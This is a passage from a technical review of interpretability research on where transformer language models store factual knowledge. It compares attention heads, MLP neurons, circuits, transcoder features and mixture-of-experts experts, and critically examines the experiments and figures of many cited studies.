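The equation also has only one b for the whole layer, so b can't store a separate capital for each country. It can shift vectors from countries towards capitals in general if "Paris" lies in roughly the same direction from "France" as "Rome" does from "Italy". In that case the MLP module holds the relation, and the link between each country and its own capital is partly in the word vectors. L9H8 may supply some of the rest.

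Capitals in GPT-2 small are an unusual test case. The model has only 12 layers and gave the right capital a probability of 5.5%. A country's name often fits into one token, so a head can move it without a module first combining several tokens. Lv and colleagues found broadly similar mechanisms in larger models, up to Llama-2 7B, and for facts about who makes a product, but these findings don't show that the same order holds for facts about landmarks and people.

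A single head can also strongly affect which capital a model gives without storing the capitals itself. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia-1.4B prompts with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. The model gave the memorised answer 43% of the time and the false one 26% of the time. They then took one "memory head" out of 384 and multiplied its value vector by −0.7, which reversed its direction. Memorised answers fell to 4%, and false ones rose to about 86%.

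London is also a place name, so this head must favour "Warsaw" for a more specific reason than the question being about geography. Its matrix promotes many geographical words, but Yu and colleagues did not test whether the matrix links Poland to Warsaw or the head reads Warsaw from an enriched state. Amplifying the head raised the share of memorised answers only to 50%. The intervention also failed on a wider set of facts, where both memorised and false answers became rarer and invalid ones more common, so the head is not a general switch between memory and context. Reversing the head's output is a stronger intervention than removing it, so the drop to 4% overstates how much the model normally relies on the head.

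### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts make different predictions about what happens when one changes the head's input or the parts after it.

| Test | The head copies the answer | The head's weights hold the fact | The head passes on the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the answer from the subject's state but keep the subject's identity | The head stops writing the answer | It still writes the answer | It still writes the name |
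| Give the head the name alone, without enrichment | It writes nothing useful | It writes the answer | It writes the name |
| Remove the later MLP modules at the last token | The answer survives | The answer survives | The answer is lost |

The first test is the most decisive and the hardest to carry out. It requires knowing which direction in the state represents "in Seattle" and which represents "the Space Needle", and the two may overlap. Even if a probe no longer detects Seattle in the state, the information may remain in a form that the head can read.

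The second test is easier, and Geva et al. and Lv et al. both ran versions of it. By this test, L9H8 is a partial store of capitals. Overall, extraction drops without enrichment, which suggests that many heads need more than the name's embedding. But early layers also have to assemble names like "Space Needle" from their tokens, so even a head that stored the fact about the tower would need those layers.

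Another option is to move weights between models. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes a design in which one-layer networks learn one set of sequences, then forget it as they learn a second. The experimenter combines the MLP weights from before the second round of training with the attention weights from after it, and tests recall of the first set. Recall above chance would show that the old MLP weights had kept something specific to those sequences. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the new attention weights might deliver the same content in a form that the old MLP module can't use. Combining the old attention weights with the new MLP weights would test whether attention stores the sequences.

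### Layers, heads and neurons on one scale

Most of these experiments examined one kind of unit. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, used the same score for layers, heads and neurons in GPT-2 large and Llama-7B. If v is what a unit writes at the last token and h is the residual stream just before, the unit's importance for the correct word w is

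Imp(v) = log p(w | h + v) − log p(w | h)

where p is the probability that the unembedding gives to w. The score needs only one run of the model, so it is cheap enough for every neuron. Yu and Ananiadou also divided each head into attention neurons. An attention neuron pairs a row of W_V, which acts as its key, with a column of W_O, which acts as its value. Unlike an MLP neuron, it has no non-linear function in between.

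Their questions had six kinds of answer. The table gives the summed scores of all attention neurons and all MLP neurons in Llama-7B.

| Kind of answer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Capital | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Country | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Colour | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Number | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| Month | 5.4 | 2.8 |

Attention contributes clearly more than the MLP modules for languages, countries and months, but clearly less for numbers. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that both kinds of module store knowledge, and that all the most important layers are deep. Their relative contribution evidently varies with the type of fact, so a study limited to capitals or countries could be misleading about other types.

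Large positive and negative scores cancel out in these totals. For languages, the positive MLP neuron scores add up to 77.4 and the net total is 2.5, so the negative scores must add up to about -75. The top 100 MLP neurons alone add up to 6.4, more than the net total for all MLP neurons. Yu and Ananiadou point out that a few hundred top neurons score about as much as all neurons together. Thousands of the remaining neurons also have strong effects, but in opposite directions.

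For each kind of answer, Yu and Ananiadou set the top 1% of attention heads to zero (seven in GPT-2 large and ten in Llama-7B).

| Model | Fall in the answer's probability | Fall for unrelated kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 53.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama-7B | 48.2% | 8.7% |

So about 1% of the heads account for roughly half of the answer's probability, and mostly for one area of knowledge. Several of the top heads were the same for languages, capitals and countries, while colours relied on different ones. This is consistent with storage by topic, but relation heads of the kind found in Pythia would also produce it, since removing a head that promotes all countries would harm every question about a country and spare questions about colours. A control within the topic would help separate the two explanations. If removing the heads mainly made the model name the wrong country, they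 would carry information about the subject, whereas if the model stopped naming countries at all, they would carry only the type of answer.

Smaller units gave stronger effects. Setting the top 200 attention neurons and top 100 MLP neurons for each sentence to zero removed more than 99% of the probability in both models, compared with 0.14% for the same number of random neurons. A large drop was likely because of how the neurons were selected, as with Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons. The comparison with random neurons shows that the score finds neurons that affect the prediction, but not that the fact is stored in those 300 neurons.

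A further experiment makes that reading less likely. Yu and Ananiadou looked for "query neurons", which help activate the neurons that promote the answer but may not promote it themselves. The query neurons for the top attention neurons were mainly MLP neurons in the lower and middle layers. Setting 1,000 of them to zero for each sentence lowered the answer's probability by about 95%, compared with about 1% for random neurons. The attention neurons in the upper layers thus depend heavily on the output of earlier MLP modules, as the three-step account predicts. Yu and Ananiadou could link only a few of the query neurons to the answer with the logit lens.

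Their importance score measures only what a unit writes directly at the last token. If an MLP module wrote "Seattle" at "le" and an attention head copied it to the last token, the head would get all the credit and the MLP module none. The scores therefore show that both kinds of module supply the answer at the end of the prompt, and that attention often supplies more of it, but they are not enough on their own to conclude that "both store knowledge".

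### What small trained models can hold

Researchers have also calculated how much each kind of module could store, and trained small networks on lists of made-up associations to see how many they can learn.

MLP modules do well in such tests. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) trains them to give the remainder of x after division by 32. Each number is represented by a random vector, so the module has to memorise the remainders and can't calculate them. The number of associations it could store grew in proportion to m·d, where m is the module's width and d is the size of the vectors, and so in proportion to its number of weights. In the paper's transformer experiments, the number of facts stored also grew in proportion to the number of parameters. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) finds the same growth under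 favourable conditions in a one-layer transformer with attention and an MLP module. It also notes that this capacity depends on vectors that overlap slightly, as in superposition.

Attention can memorise examples without an MLP module. *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions about the inputs, a single attention layer can memorise a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to its number of heads. In the proof, different heads memorise different examples, and the softmax helps assign examples to heads. This is a lower bound, so a real layer may memorise more.

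The two lines of work conflict over which kind of module stores associations more efficiently. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) compares an attention-only network with a network of one head and an MLP module, both with the same number of parameters. Accuracy grew linearly with parameters in the attention-only network but not in the one with the MLP module. This doesn't establish that MLP weights are worse at storage, because the MLP network had to combine all the words of the input with a single head, which may have been the bottleneck. The result also seems to contradict the proportional growth in the other MLP experiments, but those measured how many associations a network could store, while this one measured accuracy.

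Lack of space is no reason to rule out attention heads as stores of facts. Using controlled datasets of facts, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured a capacity of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter for whole language models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. In GPT-2 XL, the heads' value and output matrices contain about 246 million weights, a quarter of the 983 million in the MLP modules. If the lower figure applied to each part of the network separately, these matrices could hold nearly 500 million bits. Choosing one city out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so that would be enough to assign a city to about 49 million subjects. This estimate is crude because the 2-bit figure describes the network as a whole and heads also use their weights for other work.

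One-layer networks also can't test the three-step account. Their only MLP module comes after their only attention layer, so nothing can enrich the subject before a head reads it. Such a network can store an association in the head, or the head can move the name and the MLP module can store the association, as Lv and colleagues propose for GPT-2 small. An experiment to compare all the proposed orders would need a network with at least two layers and a known set of facts.

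## Groups of components, learned features and experts

Neurons, heads and MLP modules are convenient units because the architecture already separates them, but training does not confine a fact to one of them. Chughtai and colleagues found that several mechanisms can add up to the right answer even though each may be too weak to produce it alone. Some researchers therefore work instead with groups of components, with features that a second network learns from the model's activations, or with the experts in mixture-of-experts models.

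### Athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, provides one reason to give up neurons as the unit of localisation. The team tried hard to explain, in terms of neurons, how Pythia-2.8B looks up the fact needed to complete prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

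For athletes whose names have two tokens, the lookup can be reduced to a small part of the network. Attention in layers 0 and 1 adds a vector for the first name to the vector for the surname. MLP modules 2 to 6 process this sum, and a linear readout gives the sport. This reduced network gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

The result is better evidence about weights than a causal trace is, because MLP module 2 receives little more than the two names. Some names hint at a sport, and a probe on the token embeddings alone beats chance. Apart from such hints, the link between athlete and sport has to come from the five modules, so their weights together can be said to hold these facts.

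Nanda and colleagues wanted to know how. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that says nothing about a Michael Duncan. For any linear function f of the summed names,

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

so a linear detector that responds to both players must also respond to at least one of the wrong combinations. The modules need their non-linearities to check that "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together.

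Two experiments gave evidence against the simplest hypothesis, that individual neurons recognise a person in one step, directly from the names, and that each then writes out everything the model knows about that person. If this were true, the five modules wouldn't depend on each other, but performance fell when the team replaced what one module passes to another with an average, especially when the first of the two was module 2. A neuron that recognises Michael Jordan should also matter for every fact about him. But when the team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. Only two facts showed a moderate correlation, and the answers to both were years.

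A third test measured how far a neuron's activation depends on the combination of names. With E as the average activation,

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(both other)

A neuron that only adds up evidence from the two names scores 0, and one that is active only for the full name scores 1. In the neurons that directly influenced the answer, typically only about 23% of the excess arose in the neuron's own non-linearity. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier neurons had contributed to the excess.

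Google DeepMind's team then considered a two-stage process in which early modules scramble each name into a vector unrelated to any other, like a hash function, and later modules look up the result. A probe for the sport should then perform at chance during the scrambling and improve sharply afterwards, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones, which would not happen if the early modules scrambled names without storing anything about athletes. A weaker version, in which the early modules also add some information about the sport, remains possible, though the team found it extremely hard to test.

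One neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, did have an obvious role. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Fixing its activation at the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which lowers a typical probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. But this neuron responds to baseball players in general, and it partly amplifies a signal that is already there. It also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

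After six or seven months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues recommended treating the early MLP modules as a lookup table and studying how later layers use its output. They think the failure to find interpretable intermediate steps may be unavoidable. Knowing which sport Tim Duncan played does not help predict which one George Brett played, so there is no general rule with intermediate steps for a researcher to recognise. That argument seems right for arbitrary facts, but the test was narrow, since the team examined mostly one kind of fact about 1,500 people in five modules with about 50,000 neurons in total.

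### Knowledge circuits

A list of the five modules in Pythia doesn't describe how information moves between them. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are the input, every attention head, every MLP module and the output. An edge connects two nodes if the later one can read what the earlier one wrote. Because of the residual stream, every pair of nodes has an edge except pairs of heads in the same layer. GPT-2 medium, with 24 layers of 16 heads, therefore has 410 nodes and 80,965 edges.

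A knowledge circuit is the subgraph that remains after a search has deleted the edges the answer doesn't need. For a fact with subject s, relation r and object o, the score of an edge e in the current graph G is

S(e) = log p(o | s, r; G) − log p(o | s, r; G without e)

where deleting an edge means setting what one node contributes to the other's input to zero. If the score is below a threshold τ, the search removes the edge for good and goes on to the next.

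Yao and colleagues built one circuit per relation from facts that the model got right, then tested each circuit with the rest of the network cut off. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the ten highest-ranked words. The table shows the share of correct answers in GPT-2 medium for four relations and the average over all 14 kinds of knowledge.

| Relation | Edges | Circuit, facts used to build it | Full model, other facts | Circuit, other facts |
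|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Person's native language | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Average | | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Random circuits of the same size scored zero on the other facts, so the search finds connections that matter. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuits sometimes beat the full model because they leave out noise from other components. A simpler explanation is that the search removes edges that lower the probability of the right answer. These edges have negative scores, so any positive threshold deletes them along with the useless edges.

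The top-ten criterion is also easy to meet. A circuit that promotes the names of languages whatever the country, as relation heads would, will often place the right one among the top ten. The jump from 0.16 to 0.75 for countries not used to build the circuit fits this explanation, and also suggests that many facts share the circuit. A circuit of this kind can show that certain connections are enough to rank the answer highly. It doesn't show which of the connected parts holds the link between a particular country and its language, and an edge into an MLP module brings all of that module's neurons into the circuit.

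Unlike a list of components, a circuit shows how the components connect. For "The official language of France is", "French" becomes the top word at the last token after MLP module 17. Three heads feed this module through edges in the circuit. One, L14H13, attends to the relation and writes words like "language". Another, L14H7, attends to "France" and already writes "French". The word "France" has almost no probability at the last token in these layers, so Yao and colleagues conclude that L14H7 extracts the answer rather than just passing on the name, as Lv and colleagues had proposed for GPT-2 small. L14H7 depends heavily on L7H14, an earlier relation head that promotes names of languages such as "Arabic". Yao and colleagues hypothesise that L7H14 may signal to L14H7 what to extract.

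Following the route can also show how a model fails to use information it has. When Yao and colleagues asked a model for the official currency of Malaysia, both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" gained strength up to layer 15. A mover head in that layer (their term for a head like L14H7) then selected "Malaysian", and the model answered wrongly. The hidden states carried the right answer, so they stored it in the weakest sense of the word.

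### Searching for a set

Yao and colleagues test one edge at a time, so their search can miss parts that matter only in combination. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* treats the set itself as the thing to find. Let m be a list with one entry per component, 1 if the experimenter intervenes on it and 0 otherwise. With N components and a limit of S on the size of the set, the aim is

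maximise ℓ(m) over all m in {0, 1}^N with at most S ones

where ℓ is the average effect over a set of prompts. For facts, the paper defines ℓ as the fall in the right answer's probability when the chosen components take their values from a run with a noisy input. Despite the name, this reverses the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues, who put clean values into a noisy run. It tests whether a set is necessary.

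Trying every set is hopeless except for very small ones. The table gives the number of sets of exactly each size.

| Size of set | 144 heads (GPT-2 small) | 1,200 heads (GPT-2 XL) | 307,200 neurons (GPT-2 XL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,296 | 719,400 | 4.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 487,344 | 2.9 × 10⁸ | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 4.8 × 10⁸ | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁴⁸ |

Testing every set of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small would take about 24,000 years at a thousand tests per second. A greedy search, which adds the best remaining head at each step, needs only 1,395 tests but may produce a poor set.

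The paper's algorithm lets each entry of m take any value from 0 to 1, so that a component's output becomes a mixture:

output = (1 − m) · current value + m · value from the noisy run

All entries start at 0.5, and gradient descent then lowers

1/(1 + ℓ(m)) + λ₁ · Σ m + λ₂ · Σ m(1 − m)

The first term falls as the effect grows. The λ₁ term favours small sets, and the λ₂ term pushes each entry towards 0 or 1, since m(1 − m) is largest at 0.5. Both penalties grow during the search. After each pass through the data, the algorithm keeps the components with m above 0.5 and stops once at most S remain.

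A test with 200 factual prompts shows most clearly what tracing one component at a time misses. The candidates were the individual entries of each MLP module's output vector, 768 per layer. The paper calls these neurons, although the term usually refers to the module's intermediate units. When the set could contain up to 10% of them, the components with the largest individual effects did worse together than the best of 1,000 random sets, both in GPT-2 small and in its smaller relative DistilGPT2. The gradient search did better than either. Many of the published scores are in the hundreds or thousands, but a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the scores must measure something else. This makes the size of the gradient search's advantage hard to interpret, and even the ranking of the methods needs some caution.

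Most of the paper's other experiments concern gender bias. In one, on GPT-2 medium, the gradient search selected more components in the first layer, while ranking components by their individual effects favoured later layers. A researcher could therefore report different locations for the same behaviour depending only on whether they score components separately or together.

The smallest set may also not be unique. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to the logit of "Seattle" and the strongest rival word has a logit of 4.5. Any five heads are enough to put "Seattle" on top, so there are 252 smallest sufficient sets, and no head belongs to all of them. To put "Seattle" below the rival, a researcher has to remove six heads, which can be done in 210 ways. A search would return one of these sets, which would make the fact appear to be stored in those particular heads.

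In practice, different searches can also find different sets of heads that score almost equally well. When the limit was 20% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the greedy and gradient searches scored 0.116 and 0.115 for gender bias. The overlap between their sets, the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set, was 0.64, so they shared about 22 of the 28 heads in each. Neither search guarantees the best set, so this doesn't prove that two optimal sets exist. Such a set is evidence that the answer suffers when all its members lose their information at once. Calling it "the" set that stores a fact would require showing that other sets don't do equally well.

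### Learned features

Sparse dictionary methods replace the architecture's parts with new units instead of combining them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activation vector from a few active units out of a very large number. Each unit, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the model's activations and often to a concept that people can recognise. A transcoder also uses a few active units, but it reconstructs an MLP module's output from the module's input, so it can take the module's place.

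Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x(l) is the residual stream that enters the features at layer l, the activations a(l) and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ(l) are

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) · a(k), summed over all layers k up to l

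JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between ŷ(l) and the real MLP output, and a penalty keeps most features inactive.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied such a transcoder, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The answer follows from two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might look them up in turn, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

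To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph. Its nodes include the features active on the prompt, and the weight of an edge is the first feature's activation times the strength of its connection to the second. They then grouped features with related meanings by hand. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features promoted "say Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently used both routes.

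Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly changed the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" left "Texas" largely intact. In the most informative test, they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from the same question asked about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the mechanism that produces the capital uses the intermediate representation of the state and works for more than one state. This is good evidence of a two-step lookup, although such strong interventions can't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes.

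The replacement model leaves a lot unexplained. Its outputs match the original's exactly on a given prompt only because the researchers add "error nodes" that contain everything the features failed to reconstruct. Without these corrections, the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small 18-layer model matched that model's next token on 50% of test prompts, all of which the model got right with less than 80% confidence. Even when the outputs match, the two models may use different mechanisms.

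The method reuses the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so an attribution graph can show what information a head moves but not why it attended to "Dallas". Researchers also prune the graph, and the default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

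A feature's encoder and decoder belong to the transcoder, so the feature is not really a place in the model's weights. Because a feature can write to many layers, the corresponding computation in the original model may involve neurons in several MLP modules. In the graph, the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas is in the connections from the "Texas" and "capital" features to "say Austin", not in the "Texas" feature itself. The strength of each connection is the sum of all the linear paths between two features, including those through attention heads, so part of the fact could be in a head's value and output matrices without any feature representing it.

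Finding a feature thus supports the claim that the model represents Texas at a certain point in its computation and, if the interventions succeed, that the answer depends on this representation. Identifying which weights hold the fact requires tracing the feature back to the model's own parameters. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues guessed that sparse autoencoders would clarify what the MLP modules produce for "Michael Jordan" but not how the parameters produce it.

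### Experts in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP modules, called experts, in place of a single large one. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. Unlike a learned feature, an expert is a definite set of weights, and the model itself determines when to use it.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used a common inconsistency between languages to look for the experts behind particular facts. A model may correctly identify *Homo habilis* in English as the species associated with the first stone tools but get the same question wrong in another language. This gives the experimenter one run in which the model recalled the fact and one in which it didn't, without adding noise.

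They tested GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and use eight per token. The procedure had five steps.

1. They asked 783 factual questions in 12, 31 or 42 languages, depending on the dataset, and kept those that the model answered correctly in some languages and wrongly in others.

2. For every question and language, they averaged the weight that the router gave each expert over all tokens, then subtracted the expert's usual weight in that language.

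3. For each expert, a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, checked whether these weights were higher in the languages with correct answers. The medians also had to differ by a minimum amount.

4. They excluded the first and last few layers, as well as experts that ranked among the most heavily used on more than 5% of a dataset's questions. They kept at most 25 experts per question.

5. They switched off all the selected experts at once and asked the question again in every language. The router replaced them with the next best experts, so each token still went to eight.

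For comparison, they switched off the experts selected for a different question, or the same number of random experts.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with selected experts | 381 | 325 |
| Selected experts per question | 20.4 of 5,760 | 16.7 of 6,144 |
| Correct answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Lost with another question's experts off | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Lost with random experts off | 5.0% | 4.4% |
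| Wrong answers that became right | 3.9% | 3.4% |

The comparison with another question's experts matters most because it shows that the selected experts are not simply ones that the model needs for any factual question. Many of the neuron studies lacked this control. The effect was still far from complete, as GLM-4.5-Air lost the answer in every language for only 69 of the 381 questions, and Qwen3-30B-A3B for 38 of 325.

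Some of the selected experts are probably there by chance. In GLM-4.5-Air, the test covered 4,480 experts across 35 layers, so a 5% significance level alone would select up to about 220 unrelated experts per question. The minimum difference and the cap of 25 remove most of these, but they don't show which of the remaining experts are related to the question. The model may also have other routes to the answer. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that switching off experts turned wrong answers into right ones more often than repeated runs normally would. If rerouting can produce a correct answer, it can also preserve one, so the 48% may understate how important the selected experts are.

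The procedure worked better with different languages than with different English wordings. When Bandarkar and colleagues repeated it with 11 English wordings of each question in one dataset, GLM-4.5-Air lost 34.5% of its correct answers, compared with 50.1% when they used 31 languages. However, the method can't be used on a fact that the model recalls in every language, and it worked markedly less well when the model answered correctly in more than 80% of them. The results therefore concern facts that the model recalls inconsistently.

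Narrowing a fact to about 20 of nearly 6,000 experts still locates it only coarsely, because experts are large. GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion parameters, about 95% of them in the mixture-of-experts blocks, which comes to roughly 17 million per expert. Twenty experts therefore have about 350 million parameters and, at 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, could hold some 700 million bits, far more than one fact needs. The experts for a question were also spread widely over the layers searched.

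Bandarkar and colleagues say their method finds experts that are important for retrieving a fact but does not establish that these experts store it. An expert might, for example, help the model recognise *Homo habilis* in Bengali. When they tried to make the router use the selected experts more often, the answers did not improve, which suggests that the experts need information from earlier layers that is missing when the model fails.

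The averaging in step 2 also includes the tokens of the model's answer, which is another complication. An expert that processes the words "Homo habilis" will have a higher weight in runs where the model has just generated them, even if it played no part in retrieving them. Comparing against another question's experts does not rule this out, since that question usually has a different answer. Recording the router's choices only up to the start of the answer would remove the problem. Asking other questions about the same species would then show whether the selected experts are specific to one fact or are used for all the model's facts about that species.

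## Whether a fact or a wording has been located

A fact triple can be worded in different ways. "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" are completed by the same object. If certain neurons or a certain layer store the triple, a search starting from either prompt should find the same location. Many of the experiments above couldn't test this because they used one prompt per fact or combined several prompts before reporting a location.

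### How far two wordings agree

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, checked it for knowledge neurons. They scored the MLP neurons separately for each wording of a fact, kept those above a threshold and compared the resulting sets. Their consistency score is

CS = (neurons selected for more than one wording) / (neurons selected for any wording)

Suppose three wordings give the neuron sets {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {f, g, h}. Of the eight different neurons, only a appears more than once, so the score is 1/8, or 0.125. A stricter version that counted only neurons common to every wording would give 0. Chen and colleagues preferred the looser version because a neuron can be mistakenly left out of one set without lowering the score.

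They applied the measure to 27,610 facts from PARAREL and called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. The invented fact above counts as consistent under this threshold, although its first two wordings share only one neuron and the third shares none with either. Even with a threshold this low, a large share of the facts were inconsistent.

| Model | Facts inconsistent by all three attribution methods | Average score of inconsistent facts | Average score of consistent facts |
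|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.03 | 0.21 to 0.25 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 55% | 0.04 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 77% | 0.03 | 0.16 to 0.19 |

Even for a consistent fact, more than four fifths of the neurons selected in LLaMA3-8b turned up for only one of the fact's wordings.

The agreement between the three attribution methods is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be, because all three are versions of integrated gradients and differ mainly in the starting point of the path. Chen and colleagues also report a highly statistically significant difference between the scores of consistent and inconsistent facts, but the scores had to differ because the facts were grouped by those same scores.

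### Erasing the neurons of one wording

Low overlap would matter less if the sets of neurons were interchangeable. To test this, Chen and colleagues set the MLP weights of one wording's neurons to zero, then asked the model the question in that wording and in the others. They also zeroed the weights for the neurons of all wordings together. These are the results for LLaMA3-8b.

| Neurons erased | Kind of fact | Answers lost, same wording | Answers lost, other wordings | Unrelated answers unchanged | Rise in perplexity |
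|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording's | Consistent | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| One wording's | Inconsistent | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| All wordings' | Consistent | 30% | 35% | 80% | 18% |
| All wordings' | Inconsistent | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |

For consistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording damages answers to the other wordings just as much. For inconsistent facts, it removes 34% of answers to the same wording but only 4% of answers to the others. Affecting the other wordings requires erasing the neurons for every wording, which doubles the model's perplexity and changes half of its unrelated answers.

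Sets that barely overlap together contain many neurons, so some of that harm may come simply from removing so many. Erasing the same number of random neurons would show how much. A bigger problem for any claim about storage is that, in the last row, the model still answered about 60% of the prompts correctly after losing every neuron that the search had picked out for any wording.

### Neurons that belong to queries

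Chen and colleagues propose an alternative that they call query localisation. They suggest that the knowledge neurons of an inconsistent fact are tied to a query, meaning one particular wording, and that attention selects which of them become active. Two differently worded questions about the capital of China could then produce "Beijing" through different sets of neurons.

To test the claim about attention, they found the tokens that received a lot of attention in each head and weakened or strengthened that attention. Weakening it lowered both the activations of the current wording's knowledge neurons and the probability of the answer. The activations of other wordings' knowledge neurons and of random neurons changed much less.

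A model with one fixed store per fact would probably behave the same way. MLP neurons at the end of the prompt get information about earlier words through attention, so disturbing attention will disturb whichever neurons respond to those words. The intervention was also broad, since it applied to every token that received more than 0.3 times the average attention. A more informative experiment would run the model on one wording with the attention weights recorded from another and check whether the other wording's neurons activate.

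Chen and colleagues add that strengthening attention had much less effect than weakening it, and they take this as a sign that attention selects and doesn't store. But strengthening a head that stored a fact and already delivered it in full would also have little effect.

### Unstable storage or unstable scores

The low scores could also come from the attribution method. Part of the problem is arithmetic. If each of k wordings selects c neurons that are always the same and n neurons that never recur, then

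CS = c / (c + k·n)

If a fact has nine wordings, about the average in PARAREL, and each wording's set contains two stable neurons and two stray ones, the score is 2/20, or 0.1. That is on the borderline, even though half of every set is stable. With three wordings, the same fact would score 0.25. With nine wordings but one stable neuron and three stray ones in each set, the score is 1/28, or about 0.036, close to the average for inconsistent facts. A score of 0.03 therefore doesn't mean that the wordings share no neurons.

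Thresholds also exaggerate the disagreement between wordings. A neuron that scores just above the cut-off for one wording and just below it for the next counts as a disagreement, though its contribution has hardly changed. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a measure without a cut-off, which compares the scores of all neurons across prompts. It is 0 when the patterns of scores have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical up to scale. If every pair of patterns is equally similar, it equals their cosine similarity. For LLaMA-2 7B, it ranges from 0.16 to 0.80 across 34 PARAREL relations, with an average of 0.46. That is far more agreement than the selected sets show for the same model, although general-purpose neurons that score highly on every prompt would also raise this figure.

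Token position also matters. Dai and colleagues' original score covers only the answer's position. Different wordings usually end in different words, and the neurons at that position have to process those words as well as the fact. A model could look up the Space Needle in the same way for every wording at "le", the subject's last token, but get a low consistency score because it finishes each sentence with different neurons. Scoring the neurons at "le" would test this.

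Unstable scores can't easily explain the erasure results, though. If each search picked at random from a pool of equally useful neurons, erasing one wording's set would hurt the other wordings about as much as its own. Some of the gap between 34% and 4% may come from counting only lost answers, since an erasure can weaken the right answer in another wording without changing the top word. Still, a gap that wide suggests the neurons matter more for their own wording.

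The best evidence against the idea that neurons belong to queries comes from the same paper. Chen and colleagues devised a selection rule that looks at all the wordings together:

score = 0.7 · (mean over wordings) − 0.3 · (standard deviation over wordings)

A neuron that scores 0.15 on each of nine wordings would never pass a cut-off of 0.2, but this rule gives it 0.105. A neuron that scores 1.0 on three of the wordings and 0 on the other six gets less, about 0.092. The rule can therefore find neurons that contribute modestly but steadily across wordings, which a search on one wording misses.

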